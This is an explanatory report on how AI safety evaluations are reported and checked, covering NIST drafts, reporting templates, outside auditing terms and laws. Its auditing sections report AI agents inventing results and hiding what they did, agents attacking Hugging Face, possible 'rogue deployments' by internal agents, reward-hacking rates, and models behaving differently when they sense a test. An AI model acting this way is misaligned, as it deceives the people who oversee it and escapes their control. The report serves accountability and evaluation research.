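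The NIST draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each test item as well as the average. With the item results, a reader can make the paired comparison between two models and correct for related questions. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. When Princeton University researchers checked transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. The furniture shop would want to know this, and the final accuracy scores didn't show it.

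A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), requires far less. The basic template it proposes for models has only one required field, which identifies the model. Evaluation is optional, so a document could conform without containing any test results. The template also leaves out filters and other safeguards around the model, because Amironesei and Dunietz found too little established practice on documenting whole systems. Industry groups or others can add stricter requirements for particular uses.

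### What they barely ask for

None of these standards calls for enough information about the contexts that testers sampled. ISED calls for evaluators to state what kind of user a test represents, such as a typical or malicious one, and NAAIMES calls for test conditions that resemble real use as far as practical. Readers also need to know where the contexts came from, how the testers chose them and what they left out. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a failure rate comes from deliberately hard prompts, like those in the harassment tests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, or from ordinary conversations.

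Most requests about variation concern repeated runs of one configuration. Princeton University urges NIST to go further and ask for the variation between runs of each task, the effect of rewording a request, and the worst outcomes as well as the average. Even when two agents have the same accuracy, one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to work around than one that fails unpredictably. But these figures would still not show whether a few customers' deployments fail far more often than the rest. To show this, a report also has to give the spread between deployments and describe the worst ones.

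The framework of Reuel and colleagues includes evaluation awareness in an item group called "contamination, gaming & awareness", but STREAM's 28 items don't cover it. Readers need the measured change in a model's behaviour when testers add or remove signs of a test.

STREAM comes closest to asking for a threshold set in advance. Its items cover which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would overturn the conclusion, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. Evaluation Cards leaves such commitments to separate registration systems, because its platform includes only details likely to appear in published documents. A complete entry would give the threshold, how certain the developer must be that the model is below it, when the developer set it, and what happens if the model exceeds it.

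STREAM also includes predictions of near-term performance, but no later check on whether they came true. Others can score a forecast only if it specifies the failure, the expected rate, a range, the grader and the date. There is little agreed practice for measuring the outcome. NIST's (2026) report on monitoring AI systems after release records repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

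Finally, a result can become outdated when the system's configuration changes. Under *EvalCards*, developers update the form after a major version change or significant extra training, so a new system prompt or a weaker filter might not trigger an update. Staufer and colleagues handle this better by asking evaluators to state what would make a result obsolete, including changes to other parts of the system or to its use, and whether and when they will repeat the test.

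### One entry, before and after

Much of the official guidance doesn't apply to a system card's claim that a model "refuses 99.2% of harmful requests". The NIST draft focuses on capabilities, NAAIMES excludes refusal and propensity tests, and STREAM would apply only if the benchmark were chemical or biological. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation.

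The table rewrites the claim with the fields a reader needs. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Rewritten entry | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In the chat app, the model gives harmful help in response to about 2.4% of difficult harmful requests. It refuses 6% of harmless requests that look similar. | 500 replies to harmless requests |
| System tested | The released snapshot of November 2, with the app's system prompt, default reasoning effort, no tools and all safeguards on. One attempt per prompt. | None |
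| Test items | 1,250 prompts, made from 125 scenarios with ten wordings each. Example: "Write a text that will get my aunt to send me her bank code." | None |
| Scoring | A reply fails if it would help someone cause the harm. A model from another company flagged 10 replies. Two people confirmed all 10 and found 5 more failures among 310 randomly chosen passes. | About 21 hours of reading |
| Uncertainty | The 95% interval for harmful help is about 1% to 6%. | A short calculation |
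| Who ran it | The developer's safety staff, with prompts from a paid contractor. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test. | None |
| Contexts sampled | Single messages in English, which the contractor wrote to be difficult. About 1 real message in 100 asks for something harmful, usually in an easier form. | Analysis of a sample of logs |
| Spread | In 300 randomly chosen business configurations, with 20 prompts each, the grader flagged 1.0% of replies. The standard deviation between configurations was 3 points. It flagged 31% in new runs of the three worst, all of which tell the model never to break character. | 6,600 replies, plus customers' permission |
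| Effect of awareness | Removing signs of a test cut mentions of testing from 40% to 12% of replies. Flagged replies rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, a change of 0.4 points (95% interval −0.6 to 1.4). | 1,250 replies |
| Threshold | Set on October 3, before testing. No release if the upper end of the interval for harmful help exceeds 10%. No access for any type of configuration with more than 20% of replies flagged. | No new runs |
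| Decision | Release on November 20. Business customers can't tell the model never to break character until a new test shows a rate below 20%. | None |
| Forecast | In the first month, the same grader will flag 5 in 100,000 app replies, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 12. The developer will publish the real rate by January 15. | 500,000 simulated replies and a million real ones |
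| Update | A change to the snapshot, system prompt or safeguards makes this entry out of date. The developer will repeat the test within a week. | 1,250 replies per change |
| Withheld | Prompts about weapons. A government institute has the full set. | Staff time |

The original figure counted the 1,240 replies that the grader passed. The readers found 5 failures in 310 of those, which suggests about 20 in all 1,240. Adding the 10 that the grader caught gives

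$$\frac{10 + 1{,}240 \times \frac{5}{310}}{1{,}250} = \frac{30}{1{,}250} = 2.4\%$$

The true failure rate is therefore about three times the rate implied by the headline score. Readers would not have seen this from a simple margin of error, which is only about half a percentage point for a score of 99.2% on 1,250 prompts.

The interval in the rewritten entry is much wider because the ten wordings of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 1,250 prompts carry about as much information as 338 independent ones. The 930 passes that nobody reread add further uncertainty.

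For harmful requests, the new claim is also based on how often the model gave harmful help instead of how often it refused. A model can refuse the request for the aunt's bank code and still be useful, for instance by explaining how such scams work so the user can warn her.

The row on spread affected the decision most. The average across business configurations was low, and a developer that looked only at that would have given every customer the same access. If the furniture shop's system prompt names its assistant and forbids it to break character, the shop's manager now knows that 2.4% is a poor estimate for that assistant.

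The row on awareness is inconclusive because the interval includes both no change and an increase larger than the original flagged rate. Readers can see that the developer looked for an effect, but that the test was too small to show whether there was one. They could not have learned this from the original sentence.

Few people will read 14 rows for every number in a system card. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that long documents can overwhelm readers, and suggest separate versions for different audiences or a structure that lets people skip parts. The row labelled "Claim", with its interval, could appear on the product page. The full table could go in the system card, and the result for each prompt could go in a data file.

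### Which fields are cheap

The testers already know the model snapshot, the settings, the number of prompts and who did the work, so reporting them takes minutes. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Evaluation Cards site, asks developers for similar settings, including the reasoning budget, the harness version and the number of attempts.

Human checks take more time, but the amount is still modest. Two people who each read 320 replies at two minutes per reply need about 21 hours in total. In this example, their reading corrected the headline result more than any other step did.

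Setting a threshold takes no computing, but it restricts what the developer can do later. A company that has published a threshold of 20% must either act on a result of 31% or explain publicly why it didn't. Developers rarely commit to such thresholds, probably more because of this restriction than because they are short of staff.

The fields on spread, awareness and the forecast need new experiments. The awareness test takes only 1,250 more replies, but its designers have to remove signs of a test without making the request easier or harder. Measuring the spread requires access to customers' configurations. For agents, it would also take 1,650 hours of running time if each of the 6,600 runs were a 15-minute task. The forecast requires past conversations, but developers without their own logs could use public ones and accept larger errors.

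A developer could therefore fill in the fields that take little work for every test, and fill in the others only for the few claims its release decision depends on. For example, a claim that the model is safe to offer to thousands of businesses probably needs a forecast of production failures, while a score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't.

### Objections to fuller reporting

**Hazardous detail.** Test questions about weapons, or descriptions of attacks that worked, could help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from that party. In the tiered disclosure ISED describes, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets detailed findings, including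 vulnerabilities. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, evaluators can describe how they built and checked it, and possibly give some made-up examples.

Tiered disclosure works well for test questions but less well for some of the proposed fields. In the invented entry, attackers can learn from the row on spread which instruction weakens the model. The developer could publish the 31% immediately and describe the configurations only after fixing them, as security researchers do with software flaws. But customers who use those configurations need the description immediately, and a private warning to thousands of businesses is unlikely to stay private. Tiered disclosure also depends on the trusted body having the time and skill to examine what it receives, and the public can't check that from a short statement.

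**Trade secrets.** Most of the fields reveal little about how a developer built its model. A failure rate per 100,000 replies doesn't reveal the architecture, the training data or even the number of users. Customers' system prompts are more sensitive, but a report can describe them in groups, as the invented entry does. Staufer and colleagues note that redaction is a simple, well-established way to protect confidential material, and that reports can describe testers' backgrounds anonymously.

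However, the developer usually decides what counts as confidential, so it can also label an embarrassing result "commercially sensitive". Competition also discourages fuller reporting. A company that reports 2.4% will look worse than a rival that reports 99.2% refusals, even if its model is safer. Buyers who understand the difference may reward the fuller report, but many will compare only the two percentages. As long as the standards are voluntary, the first developer to report more fully takes on most of this disadvantage.

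*EvalCards* keeps its form short to limit the burden on small developers, and it lets them report whatever tests they have run. It also argues that a team able to train a model with billions of parameters can probably afford a standard set of tests. That is reasonable for a set of benchmarks, but not for testing 300 configurations or simulating half a million conversations. The argument also doesn't apply to the many small developers who adapt someone else's model and never pay for the original training. Reuel and colleagues try to reduce the work by extracting details automatically from existing sources, which helps only with details that somebody has already published.

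ISED proposes making disclosure proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. This is better than basing it on company size, because a small company can release a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues consider reporting especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer often can't reverse such a release. A promise to update the entry or withdraw access does little once other people have copies. Under a proportionate rule, some small developers of high-risk models would still have to pay for tests they can't easily afford, share the tests with others, or not release the model.

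*EvalCards* warns of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or methodologically weak. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. Most of the standards are open to this because they assess the description of a test and not its quality. For example, when Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, a report could get full marks for the item on review if it said it had had no review and justified that.

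One reply is to stop treating a completed form as a good result. The EvalEval Coalition treats each published result as a claim and each empty field as "a claim not made". Developers then have no overall grade to maximise, and readers look for the fields relevant to their own decisions. But buyers and regulators still like a single grade, and someone will probably calculate one.

The forecast is harder to game than the other fields because the outcome depends on what happens after release. A developer could still forecast a range too wide to be wrong, or choose a failure whose rate barely changes between models. Scoring the forecast against the previous model's rate would expose both tricks, because a useful forecast has to do better than assuming no change. This scoring would not expose a grader that misses the same failures before and after release.

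No reporting template can protect readers from false entries. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The company could have entered the same false data in a more detailed template. Detecting false data takes someone who can repeat the measurements.

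## Having a report checked by outsiders

How much of a report an outsider can repeat depends on what the developer lets them see. Anyone who buys access to a model can test it with new questions, but they can't find out how many unpublished tests the developer ran, or whether the developer set its threshold before seeing the results.

### Levels of access

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What they still take on trust |
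|---|---|---|
| The public model | Whether a published score holds up on the same or similar questions | What the model can do without safeguards; unpublished tests |
| The model without its safeguards | What an attacker could do after getting past them; whether a low score came from refusals | How the developer's staff use the model |
| Internal documents and logs | Whether the public summary matches the full results; what went wrong in real work | That the developer handed over every relevant record |
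| Staff, code and systems on site | How the developer produced and selected the records | Anything outside the agreed questions and dates |

Outsiders can expose many faulty tests with only public access. For example, the honesty test that the furniture shop's manager read about lacked questions with known answers, and an outsider could add them with just the test items and a paid account.

Outsiders need more access to check claims about dangerous skills, because a model that refuses to answer can look like one that doesn't know the answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. It also tests versions as close as possible to the planned product, and it states in its reports which version it used for each test.

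Such testers usually work remotely. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic's outside testers used an API set not to store content. They sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and the company tried to reproduce those findings on both the early snapshots and the final model. This helps readers learn whether a fault found in an early snapshot was still present at release.

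Outsiders can also check a report by reading unpublished documents. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone with only the public version could not tell whether those five passages weakened the argument.

METR got broader access for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used these models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

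The Frontier Risk Report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Customers could not have found these incidents by testing the public models. The count doesn't show how often agents behave this way, and it depends on what each company noticed, recorded and shared. A company that monitors its agents closely may contribute more incidents than one that doesn't.

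No current check can rule out that a developer is deliberately deceiving its auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at level 1. At level 2, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company. They could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

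"External testing" in a system card can refer to very different kinds of work. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. Someone reviewing the methods may find a flaw in a test's design without running the model. The subject experts may never see how the company scored the model they tried.

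### The terms of the investigation at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is unusually useful for judging outside reports because Wijk and colleagues describe the terms they worked under. The table compares the access the three investigators got with the access METR had said such investigators need, as summarised by The Decoder.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
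|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |

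The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to work out whether they had been given enough. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board.

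They then picked 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. With a sample this small, up to about 3% of the activity could have come from agents they never saw, even if they had traced all 100 messages. Still, this is much better evidence than the developer's word. Wijk and colleagues also say where they had only the developer's word. For example, OpenAI told them that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign of redaction.

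OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in outline, but it could remove any other private information from the published text. The report opens with a statement that, except where marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One marked restriction was on quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets.

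A statement like this lets readers tell a poorly supported argument from one whose evidence is hidden. The statement still depends on the investigators' judgement of what was important.

The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol. They admit that their work depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions. OpenAI's comments led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions, so readers have more reason to suspect that the tone was softened than that the findings are false.

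The agreed scope matters as much as the money. OpenAI and the investigators settled on seven questions. OpenAI had asked to add one of them, whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before it came out, so their work doesn't confirm it.

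A commenter on the post by Wijk and colleagues blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter said investigators should have, by law if necessary, the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US transport accidents. That would remove the developer's control over scope and redaction. A voluntary visit was quicker to arrange. The investigators arrived on the day they reached the agreement, less than three weeks after the attack.

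### Time, money and independence

Outside testers mostly work by invitation. Safety testing depends on voluntary cooperation by the model companies, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate the terms.

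Short deadlines are one result. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. It narrowed its assessment to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside tests, testers often need 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Short deadlines mainly weaken findings that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A developer that cites such a finding as reassurance should state next to it how many days the outside testers had.

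Independence is harder to judge than time because money is only part of it. METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies or their employees. But it needs the companies' private models, saves money through free access to their products, and shares a building with some of their staff. Some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. SecureBio accepts money for some assessments, though never on condition of a particular result, and states in each report whether it was paid.

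Under either arrangement, a developer can still decline to invite a critical tester again, and this is the main pressure on testers. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would probably leave few qualified testers. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in safety assurance, says that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers.

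Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators could give them more time. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access similar to that of Anthropic employees. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to do the same, but NPR reported only that he was interested in such an arrangement.

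An embedded evaluator could see what even a six-day visit would miss, such as a test the developer dropped after a bad result or a threshold it moved. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Employee-like access makes a report more credible to the public only if the evaluator can publish findings the developer dislikes.

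Common rules would help readers compare outside reports. Some guidance exists, including AEF-1 and the best-practice document by an international network of government institutes, which UK AISI describes as support for third-party evaluators, but no evaluator has to follow either. SecureBio follows a fairly strict version of AEF-1. SecureBio controls its own analysis and wording, and developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but have no authority to hide poor performance. It also keeps some tasks secret from everyone outside and compares a model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the rest, which can reveal that the model was exposed to the test before.

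Brundage and colleagues would go further by calling for compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The developers' own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), is more cautious and supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise.

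### Testing without an invitation

Outsiders can avoid much of this dependence by testing public models at their own expense. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1 with 17 benchmarks. It says it pays for these public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. Others can reuse the results if they credit the source.

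One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays figures from TechCrunch for 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. A developer whose model comes last is unlikely to include that comparison in its own system card.

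The usual checks still apply. There were only 25 scenarios, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs. The gap between first and last is far too large to be due to chance, but small gaps near the top could be. Readers need to check which version a figure describes, since Gray Swan's press release lists GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra, among the models with the lowest rates.

Gray Swan has possible conflicts of interest too, since it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which makes models that the tracker ranks. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, with a 94.3% chance of being compromised across 15 attacks. That result is some evidence against favouritism, but it doesn't show how fair the 12 joint benchmarks are, because Gray Swan lists prompt injection separately from them.

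The public also can't test a model that hasn't been released yet or that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model.

### What the law requires

By December 2026 several governments had rules about what developers must report, but few of those rules concern whether the tests are any good.

| Rule | Main requirement | Does it reach the validity of the tests? |
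|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A report on each high-risk general-purpose model, sent to the EU's AI Office | Yes, for companies that sign |
| European Commission's powers, since August 2026 | Access to a model when the Commission decides to evaluate it | Yes, when the Commission uses them |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | No, mainly publication |
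| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and prompt reports of serious incidents | No, mainly publication |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Annual audits | Only if auditors examine the tests themselves |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Only if the company and its auditor choose to |

The EU has the strongest rules on measurement. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories describe their tests in a model report and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Under the Code, tests should be free of internal flaws, and their results should be reproducible and hold outside test conditions. The Code also calls for outside evaluation in many cases, with exceptions. The AI Act itself only recommends outside evaluation, according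 to NPR.

The public may see little of the result, because the full model report goes to the AI Office. The public may also see little of the technical documentation, which the Code covers under separate rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep that documentation current and preserve it for at least ten years after release, but the Code only recommends publishing it.

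The Commission can check a developer's claims by testing the model itself. The AI Act mentions access through APIs and other technical means, including source code. In comments on draft rules for these evaluations, Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed wording that extends access to model weights, the systems that host the model, and everything the developer's employees can reach. If the final rules keep that wording, the Commission could demand more access than the investigators at OpenAI received by invitation.

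California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rules out inventing a score, but not honestly publishing the result of a badly designed test. New York's law has a similar gap.

NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluation. Illinois would require annual audits from 2028, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without checking whether its tests measure what the company claims. California also considered rules for AI auditors in 2026. Rules about who may audit can make auditors more independent, but they improve the measurements only if auditors have to examine how the measurements were made.

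Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House accord. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an outsider assess their safety practices. The accord covers more of the industry's leading companies than any single outside investigation has, and it took effect without legislation. But there is no legal penalty for breaking the pledge, and a company could fulfill it by hiring an auditor who reads its procedures without running any tests.
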